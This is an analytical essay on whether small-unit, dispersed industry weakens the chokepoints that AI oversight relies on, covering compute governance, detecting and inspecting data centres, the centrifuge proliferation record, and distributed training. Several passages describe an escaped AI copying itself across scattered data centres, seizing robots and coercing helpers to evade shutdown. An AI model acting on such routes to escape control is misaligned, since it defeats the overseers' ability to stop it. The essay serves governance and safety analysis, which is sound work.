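# Would industry built from many small units remove the chokepoints that human oversight of AI relies on?

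## What a chokepoint lets an overseer do, and what building from small units changes

A gigawatt of generating capacity can be one nuclear reactor or a million solar panels rated at one kilowatt each, though the panels produce less energy over a year because of nights and clouds. This comparison comes from an article in The Conversation about which sort of project governments should fund for the sake of the climate, but it is also relevant to the control of AI. A government that wants to shut down the reactor has one site to find and one operator to give orders to. With the panels, it may face a million rooftops and a million owners. But the panels could also all stand in one desert, belong to one company and come from one factory.

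Human oversight of AI relies in part on industry needing large facilities that are slow to build. AI systems run on computer chips, and most of the advanced chips sit in large data centres, which depend on power stations, mines and chip factories that take years to build. Some stages in this chain are chokepoints, meaning that few actors control them, others cannot soon replace them, and whoever controls them can watch or stop a whole activity. Two arguments about AI risk depend on chokepoints. One is that governments can regulate AI through its chips and data centres. The other is that an AI system that had escaped human control could not quickly build its own industrial base. Both arguments assume large facilities, and it is not obvious how much of either would still hold if many small, factory-made units took over the work.

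### Governing AI through its hardware

Compute is the hardware that developers use to train and run AI systems, and the work that hardware does. Compute governance means regulating AI by tracking, allocating or limiting compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue for this approach in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compare compute with the other ingredients of an AI system (data, algorithms and skilled people) and find that four properties make compute easier to govern.

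Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips with fast connections between them. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips at Amazon's cloud division. Each eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Data centres of the kind that trained GPT-4 probably exceed 100 megawatts, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 such sites existed in 2023.

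Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, most simply by unplugging it, whereas a published algorithm is hard to withhold because anyone with a copy can make another. Compute is quantifiable too. Officials can count chips and compare their operations per second, memory and bandwidth, which lets them set numerical thresholds in rules. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, if they had fast internal links and sat in a single data centre.

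The last property is a concentrated supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. To print the finest circuit patterns on silicon wafers, it depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the main type of AI chip.

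Size affects some of these properties more than others. A single chip on a desk is as countable as one in a warehouse, and its owner can unplug it just as easily. TSMC's position is the same wherever its customers put the chips. But smaller installations are less detectable. One eight-chip server draws roughly as much power as eight American homes use on average, too little to be noticed from orbit.

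Sastry and colleagues list several weak spots themselves. An owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. A developer could also use distributed training, which spreads the training of one model across several distant sites and could make each site less conspicuous. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, add that better algorithms and chips keep lowering the power and money needed for any given capability, which makes compute harder to detect and to withhold. They argue that the most capable models will still come from a few heavy spenders as long as extra scale brings benefits. That is reasonable for risks that only the most capable model poses, but less so for a capability that stays dangerous after it has become cheap. Several people who co-wrote the full study worked at OpenAI, and *Computing Power and the Governance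 of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, calls suspicion about this healthy.

### Why mines, grids and chip factories might slow an AI

The physical-barrier argument holds that the need for mines, power plants and factories, and the time it takes to build them, would slow or prevent an AI takeover. An essay from AI Impacts, a research group, makes this argument about an AI with long-term goals, which would need to keep running. Such an AI would depend on an electric grid that people operate and repair, and on GPUs that last about five to seven years. Replacement GPUs come from a supply chain with only a few key firms at each step, scattered across the world, where engineers pass much of the skill to one another without writing it down. If the AI killed everybody, it would eventually stop running too. It could learn chipmaking and grid maintenance beforehand, but it would have to practise,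 and people would notice an AI running its own chip factory far more easily than they would notice deception about its aims.

A commenter on that essay objected that it doesn't consider how an AI might try to solve the problem, and so leaves out obvious partial workarounds. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, comes closer to considering this. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she describes a "self-sufficient" AI population that could keep making copies of itself if every human died. With hardware like today's, such a population would need robots to maintain its power supply and buildings. To grow, it would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power sources for them.

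Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty, and his median estimate is fifty years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they attribute much of their disagreement to robots and unwritten skill. Lee suspects that if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that unwritten skill because automating it is profitable, and that more capable systems will learn unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. Nobody has measured how far along this is. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them running, and she would like somebody to map the whole production chain to find out.

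The argument has limits even if Lee is right about robots. A Scientific American analysis of extinction scenarios lists the ability to carry on without humans among four things a hostile AI would need, but causing extinction requires more than taking control. Cotra points out that AI systems might take over and stay in control while people still did key physical jobs for them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that once robots can extract materials and build factories, power plants, chips and more robots, the industrial base can double repeatedly without human labour. On that view the physical barrier is temporary, and what matters is how long it lasts and whether anyone notices it ending.

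### Two parties under oversight

Compute governance mainly targets developers and states, which buy chips, apply for permits, sign electricity contracts and can be penalised in court or at a border. The physical-barrier argument is about an AI system itself, which may have no such ties. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an escaped AI agent that copies itself into scattered data centres and takes over robots to gain a physical foothold. An export ban on new chips does little against such a system in its first weeks, because it runs on hardware that other people have already bought. Stopping it depends on whether anyone can find and switch off those machines, and later on whether the system can replace them as they wear out.

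The same change in industry can push the two cases in opposite directions. If a million people each own and mend a small generator, a government that wants to police the generators has to deal with a million owners, but an AI that wants the electricity has to persuade those same people. AI Impacts reckons that persuading a large and scattered group is significantly harder than persuading a small, selected one. Automation removes this obstacle for the AI. As *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) observes, a misaligned AI (one pursuing aims its makers did not intend) could control automated factories and grids much more easily than ones that need human labour. Cotra argues that once an AI population needs only hundreds or thousands of people, a few coerced or willing helpers become a serious danger. The physical-barrier argument therefore depends a good deal on whether small units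 still need people to run them.

### Four functions of a chokepoint

Sastry and colleagues say that compute gives policymakers three capacities, which they call visibility, allocation and enforcement. The physical-barrier argument relies on a fourth, which is delay. A chokepoint can therefore let an overseer see activity, deny inputs, stop what is already running, and gain time because construction is slow. An overseer can have one of these without the others.

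Seeing what AI developers are doing requires the least of an overseer, but the view is still partial. A regulator can find a data centre from satellite images and power contracts, but most large data centres hold general-purpose machines, and most AI developers rent their chips. To learn what a data centre is used for, the regulator needs its owner to keep records of customers' use and hand them over.

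Denying inputs limits how many new units factories can make each year but doesn't affect the units already in use. It also becomes less effective with use. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that a chokepoint's power depends not only on market share but also on switching costs, inventories and the time rivals need to build new capacity. Using that power prompts the other side to stockpile, find substitutes and build a parallel industry. Sastry and colleagues mention reports that buyers in China stockpiled chipmaking equipment before expected controls took effect.

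To stop an AI system, an overseer has to reach machines that are already running. A cloud company can cut off a customer at once. But running one copy of a trained model may take only a few dozen chips, compared with the tens of thousands used to train it, so copies can keep running in places with too few chips to train them. There is also a social obstacle. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that if finance, medicine or communications come to depend on an AI system, an organisation may keep the legal right and the physical means to turn it off but be unable to accept the disruption. Tested fallback systems would reduce that disruption.

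A chokepoint also gives an overseer more time, which is attractive because the overseer doesn't have to act at the moment of danger. Extreme ultraviolet lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and anyone trying to duplicate it in secret would presumably need a long time too. Of the things a chokepoint does, this delay is the one small units most clearly threaten. A nuclear station can take decades to get running, while equivalent solar power takes years to install, according to The Conversation's article.

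### Granular and lumpy technologies

The contrast between "granular" and "lumpy" technologies comes from *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020). Capacity in a granular technology grows by adding copies of a small, cheap unit, while capacity in a lumpy one grows by building bigger plants, which are costly and indivisible. Technologies fall on a continuum between the two, which the paper measures by the size of one unit in megawatts or its cost in dollars.

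Wilson and colleagues found that, across a wide range of energy technologies, those with cheaper units spread faster from 1 to 50 per cent of their market, though unit cost accounted for only about 22 per cent of the variation in speed. Costs also fell faster with experience for smaller units. In a set of 350 electricity projects, cost overruns tended to get worse as hydroelectric, nuclear and other thermal plants got larger, but to shrink as solar and wind plants got larger. None of the study's nine measures concerns control, such as whether anyone could monitor a small-unit technology, ration it or turn it off, so the results apply to those questions only by inference, mostly from construction speed. They also found no small-unit substitute for steel or cement works, both of which an AI building its own industry with present methods would have a use for.

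### What "small and dispersed" runs together

Industry built from small units need not have small sites, many owners or many suppliers, though people tend to picture these together. Unit size is the size of one machine, while site size is the size of the place where machines stand together. The number of owners determines how many people or firms an overseer has to deal with, and the number of suppliers determines how many makers could withhold new units.

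AI chips show that an industry can be built from small units and still have chokepoints. By the figures above, one H100 with its share of the server draws about 1.3 kilowatts, similar in scale to the solar panel. A one-gigawatt data centre would hold about 780,000 of these chips if cooling took no power, so it is already roughly a million small units. It is still conspicuous because developers gather the chips in one place to reduce communication overhead. Outside China, three companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominate the market for renting such hardware, and the chips come from the short list of suppliers already named. Smartphones also carry AI chips and are spread among billions of owners, but Sastry and colleagues do not expect those chips to be suitable for training or running the most powerful models.

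Solar panels are similar. Wilson and colleagues note that the same mass-produced module can serve a household or a large firm, so you can't tell from its size who owns it or how many are installed together. You can tell little about the makers either, since a few large manufacturers can produce a very large number of small machines. If anything, small units favour big factories. In research that Wilson and colleagues cite, tenfold increases in the output of solar factories explain more than a third of the fall in module costs between 2001 and 2012. They also warn that standard designs can lead to winner-takes-all markets.

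Small units make dispersal possible, because a site can't be smaller than the machine it holds. Whether owners then disperse them depends on other things, such as communication costs for chips. Seeing activity depends mostly on site size, because many megawatts in one place make a site easier to detect. Denying inputs depends on the number of suppliers and on how much stock users already hold. Stopping activity depends on how many sites and owners an order has to reach, and on how much those owners need the machines. Of the four functions, only gaining time depends at all directly on unit size, and even then some of the delay may move from building a reactor to building the factory that makes solar panels.

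## Finding and inspecting many small sites, and the case of uranium enrichment

A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts day and night. Almost all of that power becomes heat, and removing it takes equipment that most buildings of that size don't have. A site like this is hard to miss, but the same chips spread across a hundred places might go unnoticed. How much this hinders an overseer depends on what the overseer wants to achieve by finding the sites.

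### What makes a large site visible

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), who work for the advocacy group Existential Risk Observatory, examine how data centres become harder to detect as they get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100s or equivalent chips fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual in satellite images. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as hospitals and hotels. With 100 chips, the cooling looks like ordinary commercial air conditioning.

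The best public test of this is small. Joshua Clymer, whose work Koopmanschap and Barten cite, built a classifier to find data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten admit that their 10-megawatt boundary rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also assume at first that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, they think an overseer can't rule out sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

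Electricity records help for a similar range of sizes. Most commercial buildings use more power at some hours than at others, while a data centre's use stays high and flat. A utility would notice a flat load of 10 megawatts, but the source might be a smelter, a paper mill or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. There are also many more candidates at smaller sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of mid-size commercial customers have loads of about 0.1 megawatts.

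People are another source of evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible ways to look for secret data centres. A small site has fewer employees who could talk about it, but a hundred small sites may well employ more people in total than one large site, and any of them could reveal something. An overseer would lose this advantage if the sites ran without staff.

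Records can trace more AI chips than cameras can, although they often lead to an owner and not to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI looked only for large sites and located the data centres that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, and that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for.

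### Reporting thresholds

A reporting threshold is the size above which an owner has to declare a site, a cluster or a training run to an authority. It lets a regulator ignore the many small cases. It also makes an undeclared large site a violation in itself, so inspectors can act without proving what the machines were doing.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements, four of which name thresholds. One would license clusters capable of 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 1,000 H100s. Another sets the threshold at 10^17, or about 100 H100s, and a third would monitor any group of more than 16. By the figures in the previous section, 16 H100s with their share of the servers draw about 20 kilowatts. All three thresholds are far below the size at which satellites find data centres reliably, and legislators can lower a threshold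 much faster than inspectors can improve detection. Compliance near these thresholds would therefore depend on honest owners or on other kinds of evidence.

Nuclear inspectors use a comparable threshold. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount somebody might be able to make a bomb from. The agency's values for this quantity are contested. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites an earlier argument that the values for the most directly usable materials are not technically defensible. An AI threshold has a further problem. The compute needed for a dangerous capability shrinks over time, unlike the material needed for a given bomb design, so the threshold has to fall towards the sizes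 that are hardest to detect.

### The arithmetic of many sites

Suppose an activity takes place at N sites, and an overseer has the same chance p of discovering each one. If the discoveries are independent, all N sites escape discovery with probability (1 − p)^N, so the overseer finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose an overseer has a 99 per cent chance of finding one large site. If the same capacity is split equally among 100 small sites, each with a 2 per cent chance of being found, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. That is not much lower than 99 per cent, even though each small site is nearly fifty times less likely to be found. But on average the overseer finds only two of the 100 sites, which hold 2 per cent of the capacity, and the chance of finding more than five is below 2 per cent.

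Whether this result is tolerable depends on what happens after a discovery. If finding one hidden site proves that a government has broken a treaty and leads other governments to impose penalties, an 87 per cent chance of exposure is a serious deterrent. If the overseer needs to shut down an AI system with copies running at all 100 sites, finding two of them achieves almost nothing. Even if the overseer could find each small site with probability 0.99, the chance of finding all 100 would be only 37 per cent.

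Sites are rarely independent, however. They may share a supplier, a contractor, technicians or a bank account, and then one discovery leads to others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using suppliers' public statements and private records to look for hidden data centres, which need many specialised components besides chips. The effect on the arithmetic is large:

| Arrangement | Chance of finding at least one site | Average share of capacity found |
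|---|---|---|
| One site, found with probability 0.99 | 99% | 99% |
| 100 independent sites, 0.02 each | 87% | 2% |
| 100 sites in ten groups of ten, where one find exposes its group | 87% | 18% |
| 100 sites, where one find exposes all the others | 87% | 87% |

These leads can help even if they are imperfect. If the first discovery exposed each of the other sites with a probability of one half, the overseer would still find about 44 per cent of the capacity on average. Containing the activity may therefore depend most on how well one discovery leads to the next, and an overseer could gain more from a supplier's customer list than from a better camera.

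Independence can also fail in a way that hurts the overseer. The 2 per cent figure might reflect doubt about whether a method works on small buildings at all. In that case a search would find either all the sites or none, and the chance of finding even one would be 2 per cent rather than 87, although the average share of capacity found would still be 2 per cent. The 87 per cent figure therefore depends on assuming independence, which nobody can check until a search has succeeded.

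An overseer will find more sites the longer they stay in place. If each site has an independent 2 per cent chance of being found each year, the overseer will have found about 18 per cent of them after ten years. That helps somewhat against a slow weapons programme, but not much against a training run that lasts a few months.

### What inspection costs

Inspecting a site takes a fixed amount of work, because a team has to travel there, get in and set up, plus an amount that rises with the number of machines to check. If owners spread the same machines over more sites, the total work of checking machines stays roughly constant, but the total fixed work grows in proportion to the number of sites. Suppose, for illustration, that a visit takes five working days plus one day for every 10,000 chips. Inspecting a single site with a million chips would take 105 days, while inspecting a thousand sites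 with 1,000 chips each would take 5,100.

Random visits can reduce this burden when many sites belong to one owner. An inspectorate that visits a tenth of all declared sites each year has an 88 per cent chance of reaching at least one of 20 sites where the same company is breaking the rules. If 20 separate companies own those sites, each has only a 10 per cent chance of being visited. Dispersed ownership therefore weakens deterrence even when the number of sites and the inspection budget stay the same.

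Looking for undeclared sites takes more work, because most visits find nothing. If a screening method wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a million ordinary buildings, inspectors would have 10,000 innocent ones to visit. Even if 100 hidden data centres also existed and the method flagged them all, fewer than one visit in a hundred would find one. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. In *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), a volume on nuclear policy that he edited, Sokolski summarises a chapter by the political scientist Patrick Roberts on how the IAEA would cope with a larger workload. More inspections must bring more false alarms, and the agency might respond by adjusting its system to filter out even more of them than it already does, which would presumably remove some real alarms too.

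A government could also keep N small by law. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which every AI chip must be kept in a monitored facility, where an operator can cut the power to all the chips from a single point. Only one of the eight proposals they compare includes such a rule. It would move the dispersed chips of owners who comply into large sites that are easy to watch. But the authorities would have to know where the chips were before they could order anyone to move them, so the rule can't replace detection.

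### How uranium enrichment became small

Nuclear weapons provide a historical test, because the plants that make material for them became much smaller. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb relies on, and enrichment raises that share. During the Second World War the United States did much of its enrichment by gaseous diffusion at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The gas centrifuge later replaced diffusion almost everywhere.

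In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer and former science adviser at the US State Department, argues that nearly every state could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled imports, and that institutions built around restricting technology will therefore be inadequate. Kemp notes that the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak, had 44 acres under one roof, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year could fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator.

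The contrast is a little unfair, since Oak Ridge was not built to supply just one bomb a year and part of the difference in size comes from output. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) avoids this problem by comparing power use per square metre. A diffusion plant uses about 10,000 watts per square metre, while a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160. That is similar to a building where people prepare food, and too little for infrared cameras to pick out. Centrifuge plants also leak so little that instruments can't detect the traces from more than a few kilometres away.

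Uranium enrichment had moved from a technology built in large units to one built from many small units, and officials saw the danger early. In 1960 John McCone, chair of the US Atomic Energy Commission, warned that a gas centrifuge plant "could be simply housed" and would need relatively little power. A contractor's report that the National Security Archive published in *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) concluded that building a small secret plant "would not be too difficult".

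The United States tried to stop the knowledge from spreading, but acted too late. Captured German and Austrian scientists had helped the Soviet Union develop a successful centrifuge, and they took their knowledge home in 1956. One of them, Gernot Zippe, repeated the work in the United States, and the American government published his reports on it. It then sent delegations to every centrifuge programme in the West to ask for secrecy. All the programmes agreed, but nine countries had successful programmes within a decade.

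### Kemp's evidence

In his chapter of Sokolski's volume, Kemp counts 20 countries that acquired centrifuges. Of these, 17 began with simple machines that export restrictions don't effectively control, and 14 reached a level suitable for weapons without foreign assistance. The unaided programmes with known dates took an average of 25 months to develop a machine ready for mass production, with a standard deviation of 11 months. Most of that work took place in the 1960s and 1970s, with poorer tools and less published information than engineers have today.

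This is good evidence that building centrifuges doesn't require much outside help. It is weaker evidence about whether controls prevent anything, because a list of countries that succeeded leaves out those that looked at the difficulties and never started. Many of the 20, such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia, were also rich or friendly with the United States, and they were not evading an embargo of the kind that Iraq or Iran later faced. On this last point, Kemp replies that the simple machines need few if any controlled goods, so a tighter embargo would have made little difference.

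He would keep the controls because, as Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports, he thinks they still limit the spread of better centrifuges and of other routes to a bomb. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he adds that running a research programme remains hard for some governments. Institutional weakness seems to have held back Libya, and possibly Iraq, and technology controls can make such weakness worse. But he rejects the hope that controls will hold indefinitely, and would put more effort into addressing the reasons states want nuclear weapons, such as threats from their neighbours and the status the weapons confer.

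Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, accepts most of this but sees more success in the existing system. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, he says that controls make the task harder by forcing states to solve every problem alone. He considers the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 the firmer barrier, because its members see a shared benefit in staying out of an arms race. He counts only nine states known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear work after joining, and says that all but Iraq and Syria gave it up, by choice or persuasion, well short of a weapon. It isn't clear how he counts North Korea, which joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal and went on to test bombs.

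### What controls, intelligence and inspections achieved

The main argument for export controls is that they delay enrichment programs. Governments used them as early as 1954, when, according to the National Security Archive, American occupation authorities in West Germany turned down Brazil's request to buy centrifuges there. Suppliers have also had to keep extending their lists. Before 1991 they mainly checked exports against a short list of specifically nuclear goods. Arms Control Wonk's *Iran's Quest For the F6 in its UF6* (2012) recounts that they added a second list, of goods with both civilian and nuclear uses, after learning what Iraq had been doing in secret for about a decade. Trade in goods on neither list remained a gap.

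The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* cites evidence that sanctions and other pressure slowed the programme, but Iran kept enriching uranium and installing centrifuges. It is difficult to tell how much export controls contributed to the slowdown. By February 2025, even Caves and Lincy, who advocate aggressive export controls, judged Iran to be much closer to producing a weapon in *Maximum Pressure on Iranian Arms Production*.

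Better measurements would settle some of this, but few exist. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) finds little hard evidence of what export controls achieved, even during the Cold War. In *Strategic Trade Professionals on the Future of Nonproliferation*, Berejikian, Conrad and Powers (2023) surveyed 85 specialists, and 93 per cent backed strict enforcement. But many of them had attended workshops run by the university centre that conducted the survey, and support among people who work on trade controls is weak evidence that the controls succeed.

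Intelligence about purchases has a stronger record, although a selective one. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from his employer's project in the Netherlands, and he later sold them to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Kemp argues in Sokolski's volume that Khan's customers were exposed because intelligence services were watching Khan. Much of what the United States knew about Libya concerned its purchases, and it knew little about the work inside the country. IAEA officials say a German engineer in the same network led them to South Africa's secret programme. Khan's drawings slowed some of his customers down, because the drawings were incomplete and the machine was hard to build.

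This is the situation in the table's bottom two rows, where sites share a supplier and one lead exposes several. Programmes that didn't share a supplier stayed hidden for longer. The Soviet Union opened its first large centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of it from Russia about 34 years later. China began work in 1961, and American analysts remained unsure about it for almost two decades. Sharing a supplier didn't guarantee quick detection, though. According to Kemp, Libya's programme went undetected for about 16 years and Iran's for up to six. North Korea eventually revealed a centrifuge plant, but when Kemp wrote, outsiders suspected that it had others and didn't know where they were.

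An intelligence service may also detect a programme long before the public learns of it. Kemp infers from newspaper reports that somebody had detected Iran's programme before January 1991. The public learned about it from non-government sources in August 2002, after it had been running for more than 15 years. Governments sometimes prefer not to act on what they know. Sokolski says that Washington did not act on intelligence about Khan and responded very late to intelligence about North Korea's enrichment.

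Inspections worked best after somebody had supplied a location. The IAEA had been inspecting Iraq's declared sites, but Iraq's centrifuge programme became known only after the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq disclosed it during an inspection. Wood and colleagues describe how inspectors went to Iran's Natanz site in the months after its exposure and found that Iran had failed to declare earlier enrichment experiments. The inspectors also found traces of highly enriched uranium, which suggested that some of the equipment had come from abroad. Iran suspended enrichment in November 2003 and resumed it in January 2006 after negotiations failed. Britain and the United States persuaded Libya to give up its programme, and most of the equipment went to the United States.

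Outsiders did not learn everything from years of inspection, though. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Atomic Archive* discusses new information about Iran's past weapons work that emerged after the 2015 nuclear agreement, notably from documents Israel had seized. Together, these cases suggest that inspectors are good at establishing what happened at a known site but rarely find unknown sites by themselves.

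### Where chips differ from centrifuges

The most important difference between centrifuges and chips is the amount of hardware. The cafeteria-sized plant runs on one generator, whereas 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The 10,000-chip site at the start of this section uses about 5,000 watts per square metre, which is half as much as a diffusion plant and about thirty times as much as a centrifuge plant, so a large data centre is much closer to Oak Ridge in power density. Infrared imaging, which is useless for finding centrifuges, therefore becomes attractive again. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes it as particularly promising for finding hidden data centres because chips give off so much heat.

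The supply of new units is also easier to control for AI than for uranium enrichment. Kemp's argument depends on many countries being able to make basic centrifuges themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a covert factory can't currently produce frontier AI chips, because it would have to be too large and complex to stay secret. As long as that remains true, governments can withhold new chips in a way they can't withhold simple centrifuges. Withholding new chips wouldn't affect those already in private hands. The million or so that might stay untraced would fill 100 sites of 10,000 chips each, or 1,000 sites of 1,000.

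Some differences make AI harder to oversee than uranium enrichment. Even the quickest detection in Kemp's record may have taken up to six years, while a developer can finish training a model in months and then copy it elsewhere. An overseer who finds the site after that may still miss copies of the model. Data centres are also far more common than enrichment plants, and nearly all of them are innocent. Civilian use was already a problem with centrifuges, because a plant that fuels one commercial reactor could produce enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year, and Wood and colleagues estimate that its owner could begin converting the plant within days.

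Kemp's preferred remedy may not carry over completely to AI either. He wants governments to reduce the security fears and the prestige that lead states to seek weapons, and he points out that most countries with centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Similar diplomacy could work on states racing to develop AI, but it would be less useful against an escaped AI system, which has no alliances to lose.

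The enrichment record also provides little evidence about large numbers of sites. Kemp's cases involve only a few plants per country, so they show how low p can be for a small site but very little about what happens when N is high. Enrichment plants in different places also don't have to exchange data in order to work, whereas a hundred data centres training one model would. That traffic would be a burden for the developer and could also give an overseer a lead.

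## AI training spread over many data centres

Until recently, developers kept nearly all the chips for a training run in one place, because data centres training a model together would have had to exchange too much data. Newer methods have cut this traffic by a factor of hundreds, which makes it easier to split a run among sites too small to stand out, but they don't reduce the number of chips the run needs.

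### Why developers gathered their chips

A developer trains a language model by feeding it batches of text. The chips use each batch to calculate adjustments to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output), and they combine these adjustments before starting the next batch. In a conventional run this happens several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer. Every connection along the way adds a delay, and over long distances even the time light takes to travel through a cable starts to matter. *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for training over the internet, says that conventional software is designed for delays of a few millionths of a second and links of hundreds of gigabits per second.

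Home internet connections typically upload about 60 megabits per second, which is far too slow for conventional training of a large model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that conventional training over such connections would take about 5,000 years for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The machines would need eight days to exchange each of about 235,000 updates.

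The main solution is to synchronise less often. With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites merge their results. This cuts traffic by a factor of up to 500, and developers can compress what remains. But the copies drift apart between merges, especially with more sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as losing a third of the compute. If that trend continued to 10,000 sites, which nobody has tested, a developer would need about six times as much compute as in a single data centre.

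Large companies now use such methods between their own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, roughly what existing connections between data centres can provide. In experiments with Google's Gemma 4 models, those trained this way averaged 64.1 per cent across benchmarks, against 64.4 per cent for those trained conventionally. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, so the results don't show that the loss would be as small for those.

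### One coordinator or none

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one body coordinates a run across several distant sites, while in decentralised training many parties contribute hardware without a central coordinator. Both rely on the same technical advances, but an overseer would deal with a single coordinating body in the first case and with many separate contributors in the second.

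Distributed training is mostly a response to electricity shortages. The largest runs may need five gigawatts by 2030, and a company can find that much power more easily in several places than in one. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. A regulator already knows these companies and can give them orders.

Decentralised training comes mainly from start-ups that want an alternative to the large companies. Kryś and colleagues estimate that these start-ups had raised about $145 million by 2025. Kryś and colleagues also think the approach could keep a few companies from controlling AI and let people contribute private data without handing it over. They describe a network with no centre, which no training system had fully achieved as of 2025.

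### How far internet training has got

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations). That was about a thousand times less compute than the largest models overall, such as xAI's Grok 4, had used. But the compute used in the largest internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier models. If both rates held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

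More runs have followed. The table shows four of the best documented, with figures from Epoch AI, *Agora* and *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). The compute figures assume six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants, with up to 112 H100 chips |
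| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with a server of eight Nvidia B200 chips |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Anyone, mostly with consumer graphics cards |

Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind, but its compute is within the range that Epoch AI had given. At a growth rate of twentyfold a year, the record should have risen about tenfold in the nine months between Epoch AI's article and October 2026. Later announcements don't show such a rise. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post on a cryptocurrency blog, reported plans for a far larger model on the network that had trained Covenant-72B, but the network's next model, Dendrite Holdings'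 *Teutonic-I*, had 10 billion parameters. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model on four machines, not a completed training run. On the public evidence, growth has slowed, though nine months is a short period and a secret run wouldn't appear in these sources.

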